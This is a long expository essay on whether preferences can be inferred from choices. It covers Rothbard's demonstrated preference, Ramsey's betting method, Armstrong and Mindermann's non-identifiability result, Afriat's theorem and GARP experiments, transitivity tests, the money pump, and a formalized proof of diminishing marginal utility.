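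Hausman takes another example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They act the same way despite having opposite preferences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma suggests describing the options as each man saw them, so that Tony chose from a list without Pizza Vesuvio and showed no preference about it. Hausman answers that, on that description, the two men made different choices, which nobody could tell from their behaviour.

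Rothbard could accept Thoma's suggestion, since he never claimed that economists could ignore the mind. But he would have to admit that an observer cannot infer a preference from behaviour alone. His defenders come close to admitting this. In Fegley and Israel's example, Murray offers Paul an apple or a pear, and Paul takes the pear. Paul may like pears, or he may like apples and want to mislead Murray. Megger goes further and argues that demonstrated preference adds nothing to our ability to interpret particular acts. Someone who has never heard of Christianity, for example, would see a baptism only as water running over a child's head.

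### Two unknowns in one choice

The American philosopher Donald Davidson put the difficulty more generally in a 1980 essay, later collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He described a choice as the result of two unknowns: how likely the person thinks the various consequences are, and how much he cares about them.

Some arithmetic shows why one choice cannot settle both. Let *c* be the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, *h* the harm of getting wet, and *p* the probability that the man gives to rain. If he weighs these sensibly, he leaves the umbrella at home when

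*p* × *h* < *c*.

If getting wet is ten times as bad for him as carrying the umbrella, leaving it behind shows that he puts the chance of rain below 10%. If getting wet is only twice as bad, it shows that he puts the chance below 50%. If we know instead that he thinks rain is 30% likely, getting wet must be less than three and a third times as bad. We can work out a limit on either quantity if we know the other, but not from the act alone.

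The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this in the 1920s. His method is roughly as follows:

1. Pick an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads.
2. Offer him a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If he doesn't mind which bet he gets, he thinks heads and tails equally likely. This reveals a belief without our knowing how much more he values the good prize.
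3. Find a third prize that he values exactly as much as the bet. Its value to him is halfway between the other two. Repeating this builds up a scale of values.
4. Use the scale to find out from his other bets how likely he thinks other events are, including rain.

This method needs many choices and assumes that the subject's beliefs and tastes stay constant and that his choices form a rational pattern. Davidson adds that the experimenter must know how the subject understands the descriptions of the bets, so meaning is a third unknown. Rothbard could not have used the method. He rejected a related one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, partly because it relied on constant tastes and on indifference (ranking two options as equally good).

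Davidson argued that if someone's beliefs and wants were not mostly coherent, we would have no grounds for saying that he had any. He therefore did not consider the demand that they form a rational pattern an ordinary hypothesis. This may be the best argument that part of the theory of choice cannot be refuted, but that part is small. It requires only rough coherence, and both the man who likes rain and the man who expects sun meet that requirement.

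### The same behaviour with opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming the person is rational. They had in mind machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

They split a person into a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all his skill, bias and error. His policy *π* is what he does in each possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit him if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

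They prove that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. More observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

Take a man who carries an umbrella when he hears that it will rain, and leaves it at home when he hears that it won't. All of these accounts fit him:

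- He wants to stay dry and is good at it.
- He wants to get wet and always does the opposite of what he should.
- He wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- He wants, in each situation, to do exactly what he does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account of the man's behaviour does not pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. One minus sign reverses the reward function and another reverses the planner, and together they leave the behaviour unchanged. The account on which he wants to get wet and gets everything backwards is therefore about as simple as the account on which he wants to stay dry. Two empty accounts, on which he wants nothing or wants only to do what he does, are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description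 of his behaviour. These results assume a programming language that was not designed to favour one answer. A realistic account also has to specify which mistakes he makes and how large they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it longer than the empty accounts.

The view that a person always wants to do exactly what he does closely resembles demonstrated preference. This view fits any behaviour and implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

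Acting requires using means that one thinks suited to one's ends, so a follower of Mises might try to exclude the man who gets everything backwards. But if the man wants to get wet and is convinced that umbrellas soak people, he is acting when he opens one, just like Mises's peasant with his magical rites. His goal is still the opposite of the one we would naturally give him.

Armstrong and Mindermann say we have to add "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observed behaviour, and that people must already share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

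They illustrate the point with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, given the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he does. These goals are opposite, but calling is rational in either case given her estimate of his cards. Someone who had watched her play when she knew Bob's cards could probably tell which explanation was true, but only by assuming, among other things, that she wanted the same thing then as now.

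Such assumptions can be very safe. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, consider someone who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the recent ones. If we assume that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, her choice is a mistake rather than a peculiar taste for betting on change, and she most likely makes it because she thinks the other side is "due". Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. We can still know what other people want despite the theorem, but only with premises about human wants and thinking that behaviour alone does not supply.

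### Do both sides gain from an exchange?

Rothbard's most ambitious use of demonstrated preference concerned trade. He wrote that a voluntary exchange demonstrates that both parties benefit, "or more strictly, expect to benefit". The qualification matters because the claim that both parties benefit needs very different support from the claim that they expect to.

Suppose Carla sells Dev her old car for £3,000. If both knew what they were doing and were free to refuse, Carla expected to be better off with the money and Dev with the car. This leaves little to investigate, because it is close to what "voluntary exchange" means. Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, objects that people who sign a contract may only be practising their handwriting. The example is deliberately silly, but even this modest claim depends on what the parties thought they were doing.

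Whether Dev gained depends on the gearbox. If it fails within a week, he will probably wish he had kept his money. Finding out how often buyers gain requires evidence such as repairs, returns, complaints or repeat custom. Repeat custom is good evidence about bread, because a disappointed customer can easily go elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about used cars or funerals, which people seldom buy. And it is evidence only if the customer's tastes are fairly stable.

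Praxeologists reply that they only ever claimed that people expect to benefit from an exchange. Fegley and Israel write that nobody denies that people regret some exchanges. They also narrow the claim by using "better off" to compare the option a person took with the options he gave up at that moment, not his life after the exchange with his life before it. Their opponents Igor Wysocki and Łukasz Dominiak had described a man who pays a blackmailer a million dollars to keep a secret. He is better off than if he had refused and the secret had come out, but worse off than if the blackmailer had left him alone. Fegley and Israel answer that only the comparison with refusing counts. Since they hold that gossip violates nobody's rights, they regard the payment as a mutually beneficial exchange like any other.

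This makes the claim consistent, but "both parties benefit" now means much less than most people would think. By the same comparison, a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber benefits too, since he would rather lose his wallet than his life. Rothbard's followers exclude this case because robbery violates the victim's rights. So they distinguish the robber from the blackmailer by a premise about who is entitled to what, not by anyone's demonstrated preference. Megger notes that such a premise is hard to reconcile with the value-free economics Rothbard wanted.

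Rothbard did not keep to his stricter wording either. By the end of the same paragraph, he had concluded that the free market "benefits all its participants" and increases social utility. The stricter wording supports only the conclusion that people expect to do better by making the trades they make than by refusing them. Someone who wants to regulate used-car dealers because buyers know too little about the cars can accept that conclusion.

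An exchange may also displease people who took no part in it. Rothbard disregarded the envious neighbour because the neighbour had not demonstrated his envy in action and might be joking about it. Caplan replies that nobody has ironclad proof that the neighbours *don't* mind, so by Rothbard's own standard we cannot say that an exchange increased social utility.

### Preferences that no act shows

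Caplan's broader objection is that people have many preferences they never express in action. He may want ice cream now, but he can buy it only after he finds a seller, and his purchase shows only what he wants then. He also knows what he would buy at prices he has never faced. And when he picks a green sweater over a blue one, he sometimes knows he would have been just as happy to toss a coin. Mises and Rothbard relied on inner experience to defend the action axiom, so Caplan thinks they cannot dismiss such experience when it reveals indifference.

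Other economists also allow for preferences about things a person cannot choose. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, mention preferring one season to another, or having views about what one would do as emperor of Rome. Hausman's example is more practical. A preference about who wins usually explains a person's vote, even though no single voter gets to choose the winner.

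Rothbard answered that indifference may matter to psychology but not to economics. In the fable of Buridan's ass, the ass stands between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose either. Rothbard pointed out that the ass has a third option, starving, which it surely ranks last, so it will let chance decide. He thought that the toss of a coin then establishes a preference. On this view, an economist needs to know only which bale the ass took. Similarly, Caplan may well feel indifferent between the sweaters, but the shop sells a green one whether he does or not. Megger thinks the most defensible version of the doctrine is that only the preferences people act on affect the economy, so a craving for ice cream doesn't affect sales if nobody acts on it.

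This works well enough for explaining sales that have already happened, but not for predicting what buyers would do at another price. Suppose the shop is thinking of charging a pound more for green sweaters. If its customers are indifferent between the colours, they will switch to blue, whereas if they strongly prefer green, most of them will pay. Past sales at equal prices may look the same in both cases. (Indifference causes Rothbard further trouble when he treats units of the same good as interchangeable.)

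Rothbard himself used rankings that no single act could show. To explain how money can reveal the distance between two preferences, he imagined a collector who would pay $10,000 for a Rembrandt and $8,000 for a Holbein, but no more than $20 for a Munnings. He said that we can observe these ranks. But if the collector buys the Rembrandt for $10,000, we learn only that he preferred it to that sum. We would have to watch him make more choices to learn the rest, and those choices would reflect a single ranking only if his tastes did not change between them.

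## Consistency across choices: what can be tested

Rothbard refused to assume that tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next, but economists who work with revealed preference do assume it. An ordinary shopper's purchases can therefore contradict their version of "people choose what they most prefer."

### Two shopping trips

A buyer has £10 to spend on each of two days, and only goods A and B are for sale. On Monday A costs £1 a unit and B costs £2, and she buys five units of B. On Tuesday A costs £2 and B costs £1, and she buys five units of A.

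On Monday, she could have bought five units of A for £5 and spent the other £5 on more of either good. If she always prefers more to less, she passed up something better than five units of A, so she must rank five units of B above five of A. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both days.

She may still have chosen what she most preferred at each moment. Her choices contradict this only if we also assume that her ranking was the same on both days, that she wanted as much as she could get of both goods, and that she knew the prices. Perhaps she changed her mind overnight, or had no use for more than five units of anything, or misread a label. We can deduce that these four claims are not all true, but we would have to ask her or watch her for longer to find out which are false.

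### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

She broke a general rule called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under this rule, if a chain of purchases ranks bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, the buyer never buys Y when X costs less.

In symbols, let pₜ be the prices on day t and xₜ the bundle she bought then, so that pₜ·xₛ is what day s's bundle would have cost on day t. Define three relations:

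- xₜ R⁰ xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ (she could have afforded xₛ when she bought xₜ).
- xₜ P⁰ xₛ if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ (she could have afforded it with money to spare).
- xₜ R xₛ if a chain of R⁰ steps leads from xₜ to xₛ.

GARP is then the condition that if xₜ R xₛ, it is not the case that xₛ P⁰ xₜ.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition captures everything that the theory implies about such purchases. In the form given by Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, the theorem is that these statements are equivalent for any finite list of prices and purchases:

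1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There is a utility function, a rule that gives every bundle a score, on which each purchase scores at least as high as anything else she could have afforded. The function is continuous, it rises as she gets more, and it is concave, which means roughly that a mixture of two bundles scores at least the average of their scores.
3. There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of days.

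The numbers Uₜ are the scores of the bundles, and λₜ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to her on day t. For the two shopping trips, the third statement requires both

U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 5λ(Monday) and U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 5λ(Tuesday).

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5(λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible because both λs are positive. So no utility function of this kind fits her choices.

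The theorem is pure mathematics, so verifying it requires no observation of behaviour. It gives an exact list of the observations that would refute the combination of stable tastes, wanting more and choosing the best, which Rothbard's principle did not. It also implies that purchases from ordinary budgets can never show that a consumer's utility is not concave. According to the survey *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), if her purchases fit any utility function for which there is always some slightly different bundle she would like better, they also fit a concave one.

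A buyer whose choices satisfy GARP has behaved as if she had a stable ranking. She may have been following a simple rule instead, such as spending everything on A.

### How bad is a violation?

GARP is all or nothing, and a shopper who wastes a penny fails it just as surely as one who wastes half her income. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. It counts a purchase as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what she spent:

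pₜ·xₛ ≤ *e* × pₜ·xₜ.

Lowering *e* discards comparisons, starting with the bundles closest in cost. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains. On both shopping trips the rejected bundle cost exactly half the budget, so the contradiction remains until *e* falls to 0.5, which is her index. This can be read as her wasting up to half her money, because each day she could have bought a bundle she ranked higher for £5.

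An index of 1 does not guarantee that choices satisfy GARP, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. Suppose the buyer takes her five units of B on Monday and then, on a day when both goods cost £1, buys ten units of A. Ten units of A would have cost exactly £10 on Monday, so GARP fails. But shrinking Monday's budget even slightly removes the comparison, so the index stays at 1.

### Tests that almost anyone would pass

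Passing the test means little if the buyer had hardly any chance to fail. If her income rises while prices stay the same, her old and new budget lines never cross, so none of her choices can violate GARP.

Even when budgets cross, few people may fail the test. On the two shopping trips, a violation requires Monday's bundle to cost less than £10 on Tuesday, and Tuesday's to cost less than £10 on Monday. Only a third of the points on each budget line meet the relevant condition. Someone who picked a point at random on each line would therefore fail one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), even though relative prices changed fourfold between the two days.

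In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding a consistency test is by simulating buyers who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many fail. If most of them pass, a real person's pass is weak evidence of a stable ranking.

Crawford and Tian show that the problem gets worse as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets and two goods, 40/49 of all possible pairs of choices (about 82%) satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast, provided that relative prices keep varying across goods without becoming extreme. A violation requires at least one bundle weighted heavily towards goods whose relative prices were low, and when there are hundreds of goods, very few of the possible ways of dividing a budget are weighted that heavily.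 The result does not show how often real shoppers would fail, because they do concentrate their spending, but it does show that the test excludes very little. In Crawford and Tian's simulations based on supermarket scanner data, the test also lost much of its power. Passing the test on grocery bills is therefore almost no evidence that a household's tastes are stable.

### Children, students and Dutch households

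Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often. They can also collect all the choices in one sitting, which leaves tastes little time to change, and then carry out just one of them, picked at random. This answers much of Rothbard's objection if people treat each choice as if it were the only one.

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry used this method with schoolchildren in Oregon and with university students. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven bundles, containing bags of crisps and boxes of fruit juice, and circled their favourite bundle on each list. They then took home their choice from one of the lists.

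| Group | Participants | Average violations | No violations | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 years old | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | – | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The simulated choosers picked each bundle as often as the real participants did, but each choice was made independently of the others. Even the seven-year-olds were much more consistent than the simulated choosers, and the eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the students.

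The experimenters had first tried economists as the adult comparison group. Most of the economists took bundles at the ends of the lists, and explained afterwards that they had wanted to avoid embarrassing violations more than they wanted the snacks. Their consistent choices therefore showed that they cared how they looked to their colleagues, but showed very little about which snacks they liked.

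Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because more of them would fail a harder test and fewer would fail an easier one. Experiments on students support this. Reinhard Sippel had 42 students choose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 24 of them (57%) violated GARP. When James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and someone else, only 9% did.

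The largest of these experiments, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), tested 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each participant saw 25 budget lines on a screen and, on each line, divided points between a blue and a red account, knowing that a random draw would pay out one account or the other with equal probability. The test was demanding, since all 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP. Only 22.8% of participants had no violations. But the average efficiency index across all participants was 0.881, against 0.659 for the random choosers, and more than half of participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the random choosers.

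Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent on average. Households had 15–19% more wealth for each one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency score of the person who handled their finances. This association changed little when Choi and colleagues accounted for past income, attitudes to risk and other likely explanations. They conclude that the score measures a general ability to make decisions. That is reasonable, but they had usable data for only about 500 households, and a correlation cannot rule out every other cause.

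So the hypothesis of a stable ranking is strictly false for most people, but it is a fairly good approximation for many of them.

### What counts as the same option

A participant who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 on the consistency index. Yet whenever blue is the more expensive account, she gives up an equal chance of winning more points in red. The index does not detect this because it allows her to value 40 points in blue differently from 40 points in red. Choi and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores as if each person had also made the mirror image of every choice, with the colours swapped. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

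That recalculation depends on the premise that colour doesn't matter to the participants. The premise is safe here, but the recorded choices don't establish it. The more distinctions an observer draws between options, the less inconsistency he finds, and with enough distinctions he finds none. For example, the buyer who bought B when B was expensive and A when A was expensive may have been buying presents and wanted to be seen spending £2 a unit. If so, she bought the same thing on both days, an expensive present, and her tastes didn't change.

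The economist Amartya Sen gave examples of seemingly inconsistent choices in which the options clearly need a different description. A guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one, because he is polite. He seems to rank an apple both above and below nothing only if "the last apple" is treated as the same option as "an apple". In another of Sen's cases, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would have learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

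But if we may always do this, the theory becomes empty again. We can label every option with the occasion on which the person chose it, such as "five units of B on Monday" and "five units of A on Tuesday". No option then appears twice, so no two choices can conflict, and the axiom holds for everyone, including the random choosers.

The philosopher John Broome discussed a man, Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone climbing. Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that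 makes it rational to prefer one of them. On this proposal, Maurice is consistent if cowardice is a good reason to care about the difference, but the same defence isn't available to someone who cares only whether it is Monday.

This restores some content, but it relies on a premise about which preferences are reasonable, and people disagree about that. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can instead fix the descriptions before he sees the choices. If he says in advance that the guest's manners are what matter, he must predict that the guest will take an apple whenever at least two are left, and the guest may prove him wrong.

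### Choosing in circles

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they rank X above Y and Y above Z, they also rank X above Z. The snack and account experiments hardly test this because they involve only two goods and ordinary budget lines. Under those conditions, any set of choices that violates GARP already contains a direct reversal between two bundles, as on the two shopping trips. Choices can form a longer cycle without such a reversal only when there are three or more goods.

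In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce intransitive choices. He reasoned that people might ignore differences that look small, and that small differences add up. An employer may care most about intelligence but distrust gaps of a few points on a test. That employer may prefer Ann to Bea and Bea to Cy because of their experience, but prefer Cy to Ann because the gap between their test scores is too big to ignore.

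Tversky built five gambles on this pattern, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each 25-cent drop in the prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of the predicted pattern. Over five weeks they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose the higher prize at least 75% of the time in every pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. Six of the eight students showed circles of this kind in their majority choices.

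Majority choices can mislead, however. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who notices where his adviser chooses to meet him. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always chooses whichever place is nearer, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is transitive every day but changes from one day to the next.

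Such a person is still not free to do anything. Whenever she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she must also rank X above Z. So if P(X,Y) is how often she chooses X over Y,

P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) − P(X,Z) ≤ 1.

Someone who takes X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time must take X over Z at least 80% of the time. The adviser's figures only just satisfy this inequality (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1). Only one of Tversky's eight students broke it by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student broke the inequality significantly in two sets, and nobody else did in any.

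This defence of transitivity drops the premise with which the section began, because it allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next, as Rothbard did. It assumes only that the frequency of each ranking stays constant. That assumption is enough to make the hypothesis testable, but the hypothesis no longer predicts any single choice.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, and compared them with models in which people choose in circles. For two-thirds of the participants about whom these models made predictions, one of the models fitted well and fitted best. The same data often fit both a changing transitive ranking and a fixed intransitive rule. Finding few circles doesn't prove much by itself either, because Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that some random ways of choosing among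 three things also look transitive most of the time.

Circular preferences seem to be uncommon outside experiments designed to produce them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people compared ways of dividing a budget, such as 42–32–26 against 25–50–25. Within each group of related comparisons, 69 participants were perfectly transitive. But only 26 ranked the alternatives in the same order from one group to the next, when the experimenters had altered all the options to a different degree. This isn't inconsistent, since the altered options were new ones. But someone who knew a participant's transitive ranking in one group could easily have been wrong about the next.

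### The money pump

Philosophers have an argument that preferences *ought* to be transitive. Suppose Nora prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lisbon and Lisbon to Rome, and has a ticket to Rome. A trader offers to swap it for a ticket to Lisbon if she pays him £1. She prefers Lisbon, so she accepts. She then pays £1 to swap Lisbon for Oslo, and another £1 to swap Oslo for Rome. Nora has the ticket she started with but is £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

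The argument needs several premises. Nora must be willing to pay £1 to satisfy each preference, and her preferences must not change while she trades. She must care about the money and not enjoy the swapping itself. She must also consider each offer without looking ahead to later ones. If she does look ahead, and a refusal ends the trading, she can see that accepting Oslo would lead her back to Rome. So she stops at Lisbon, having paid £1 for a city she prefers to the one she had. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz responded in 2000 with a scheme that exploits even someone who plans ahead, in which the trader keeps coming back after a refusal. The scheme works only if she is confident that she will choose rationally at every later stage.

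Economists have turned the pump into another measure of inconsistency, the money pump index, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes as the amount that someone could extract from a person for each violation of GARP. If prices kept alternating as they did on the two shopping trips, a trader could buy five units of each good for £5 on the day it was cheap and sell them to the buyer for £10 on the day it was expensive. He would make £10 out of every £20 she spent.

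The argument is about what could happen to a person with circular preferences, and its last premise is that it is irrational to be open to such a loss. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that Nora has a reason to revise her preferences. To conclude that she will revise them, or that nobody has such preferences, we would need the further premise that people are rational in this respect, which is what the experiments were testing. When Tversky explained transitivity to his students after the experiment, they accepted it as a standard and told him they were almost certain that their own preferences had met it.

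## Diminishing marginal utility with every premise written out

Diminishing marginal utility is probably the best-known law that praxeologists claim to have deduced. Roughly, the more units of a good someone has, the less one more unit is worth to him. The consistency experiments compared choices people made at different prices or on different occasions, but this law concerns a single moment, so praxeologists can defend it without assuming that tastes stay the same.

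Mises argued for diminishing marginal utility in *Human Action*. A man with a few units of a good puts them to the uses he finds most urgent. If he gets another unit, he can use it only for something less urgent than any of these. If he loses a unit, he gives up the least urgent use. Mises called this least urgent use the marginal employment of the good, and the usefulness of that employment to the man is the good's marginal utility.

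Rothbard's version, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, is about a man with six horses and ten possible uses for a horse. He ranks the uses, and his horses serve the top six, with pleasure riding sixth. He rides Seabiscuit for pleasure and uses Man o' War to pull a wagon, which he ranks higher. If he loses Man o' War, he moves Seabiscuit to the wagon and stops riding for pleasure, so he gives up the same use whichever horse he loses. Rothbard concluded that he had derived the law "from the fundamental axiom of human action".

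### Karl Menger's warning

In the 1930s Mises told the mathematician Karl Menger that some laws of economics could be proved. His example was the law of diminishing returns in production. If a farmer keeps adding workers to the same field, each one eventually adds less to the harvest than the one before. Menger examined the proofs that economists had published, including Mises's own, and reported in 1936 that none of them worked.

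The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had argued roughly as follows. Suppose a farmer has half as many workers as before. He could put them all on half the field, where they would produce half the old output, and let grass grow on the other half. Counting the grass, he would get more per worker than he did with the full workforce. So output per worker falls as the number of workers rises.

That argument is valid on Wicksell's assumptions, but it proves only that output per worker falls, not that each extra worker adds less. Suppose a field yields ten sacks of wild fruit when nobody works on it, and each worker adds two more. Output per worker is then 12 sacks with one worker, 7 with two and 4 with five, yet the fifth worker adds exactly as much as the first. Menger also showed that the law could not be proved from the assumptions economists usually made. He concluded that experience had to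 settle whether it was true. Mises wrote to Menger that he had learned a great deal from the paper.

Diminishing marginal utility is a different law, so a gap in the other law's proofs isn't evidence of a gap in the proofs of this one. But Mises and Rothbard also argued for it in ordinary prose, where a missing premise is easy to overlook.

### The formal system

In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) rewrite the argument for diminishing marginal utility in formal logic. They list every premise and cite the premises used at each step. They support praxeology, and Walter Block has defended the synthetic a priori against Linsbichler. They still hold that no statistical test could refute laws of this kind.

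Their language describes five sorts of object: people, actions, ends, things and times. Six relations connect them:

- A person performs an action at a time.
- An action is available to a person at a time.
- An action aims at an end.
- An action uses a thing.
- A person ranks one end above another at a time.
- One time comes before another.

The base axioms are, in outline, that time moves forward in separate steps, everybody always has some action available, and each person performs exactly one action at a time, with exactly one end. At any moment a person ranks all the ends he could pursue, without ties or circles. If he chooses one end over another he could have pursued, he ranks the chosen one higher. Some things are scarce. It follows that whenever someone could pursue either of two ends, he forgoes at least one of them, which is the economist's idea of opportunity cost.

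Some of these axioms are stronger than they look. Under them, everybody acts at every moment, and every moment has a successor. Taken literally, this means that nobody ever dies, and that nobody sleeps unless sleeping is an action. The ranking also covers ends that the person has never chosen. Komendarczyk and colleagues admit that no finite record of choices could establish such a ranking, and they call this their clearest example of a hidden premise.

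To show that its axioms do not contradict one another, the paper describes an imaginary Robinson Crusoe who satisfies all of them. He builds a net, then a boat, and from then on alternates daily between fishing in deep water and fishing from the shore. He has to alternate because one axiom requires that a person who uses a thing always passes up some other opportunity to use it. A Crusoe who took his boat out every day would break this axiom. Lean, a computer program that checks proofs symbol by symbol, verified that the alternating Crusoe satisfies all the axioms. Since no model can satisfy contradictory axioms, this proves that they are consistent, but it is not evidence that real people satisfy them.

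### Five more premises

The law of diminishing marginal utility does not follow from these axioms. The base language has no term for a good or for a unit of it, and Crusoe performs only one action at a time, whereas the law is about how he would divide up a whole stock. Komendarczyk and colleagues therefore add goods, units of goods, and a relation of allotting: at a given moment, a person intends this unit for that end. They then add five premises, which they label MU0 to MU4. (To derive anything about labour they need a further axiom.)

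In their example, Crusoe has three buckets of water and ranks four uses for them in the order Drink, Cook, Wash, Garden. He allots one bucket to each of the first three uses, leaving none for the garden.

| Premise | In plain words | In the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MU0 | Each unit has at most one use | The washing bucket is only for washing | The theorem and its corollary need it |
| MU1 | People allot a unit only to uses that the good can serve | Crusoe doesn't count on water to feed him | The theorem and its corollary need it |
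| MU2 | Any unit can do whatever another unit of the same good can do | He could drink from any of the three buckets | It gives "another unit of water" a meaning |
| MU3 | At least one good is too scarce for all its uses | The garden stays dry | It excludes a world in which everything is free |
| MU4 | Nobody leaves a use unserved while putting the same good to a lower-ranked use | He doesn't wash and go thirsty | Only the corollary needs it |

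To prove the theorem, let *S* be the set of uses that Crusoe's buckets serve, and let *e* be the lowest-ranked use in *S*.

1. Exactly one bucket serves *e*, and by MU0 it serves nothing else. If we take it away, *S* loses *e* and keeps everything else.
2. If anything is left, one of the remaining uses ranks lowest. Call it *e*\*. There must be one because the uses are finite in number and Crusoe ranks them all without ties or circles. MU1 is needed here, to make sure that they are among the ends he ranks.
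3. Since *e*\* was in *S* from the start, and *e* was the lowest member of *S*, *e*\* ranks above *e*.

With three buckets, *e* is Wash and *e*\* is Cook. The marginal bucket is worth a wash when he has three and a cooked meal when he has two. By the corollary, the remaining allotment still has no gaps, so we can take away another bucket and apply the theorem again, which shows that the marginal bucket is worth a drink when he has one.

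Crusoe also has two fish, one to eat tonight and one to store for tomorrow. He ranks storing a fish above washing, so he would rather lose a bucket of water than a fish, even though water serves his most urgent want. Rothbard used the same reasoning to explain why people value an ounce of platinum more than a loaf of bread. They compare one more loaf with one more ounce, and they already have plenty of bread.

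### How much the theorem proves

The theorem amounts to the fact that when you remove the last item from a ranked list, the new last item ranks higher than the old one did. It holds even if Crusoe foolishly allots his three buckets of water to cooking, washing and the garden, in that order, and leaves himself nothing to drink. His marginal bucket is then worth a watered garden, and if he had only two buckets it would be worth a wash, which he ranks higher.

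Mises went further and claimed that a man who gets an *extra* unit will use it for something less urgent than before. But if the foolish Crusoe finds a fourth bucket and comes to his senses, he will drink it, and so use it for his most urgent want. To exclude this case, we need MU4 to hold both before and after he finds the bucket, and his ranking to stay the same. Rothbard's story about the horses needs similar premises, because the theorem covers only the loss of the unit in the lowest-ranked use, as Komendarczyk and colleagues point out. When Crusoe spills his drinking water, he gives up washing only if he is willing and able to drink the washing water.

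Most of what is interesting in the law comes from MU4, which has exceptions. Suppose Crusoe drinks coconut milk and keeps his water for cooking and washing. He could drink the water, but he puts it to uses he ranks below quenching his thirst. He has broken MU4, yet he is behaving sensibly. Komendarczyk and colleagues recognise that this problem arises whenever two goods can serve the same use, but they leave it to later work. The omission is large because most goods have substitutes.

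Other exceptions are less sensible. A woman keeps £20 in a jar for Christmas presents and goes without lunch, although she would say that lunch matters more to her. A defender of MU4 can answer that she must have ranked the presents higher because she kept the money for them, but if we always infer people's rankings from their choices, no choice can violate MU4.

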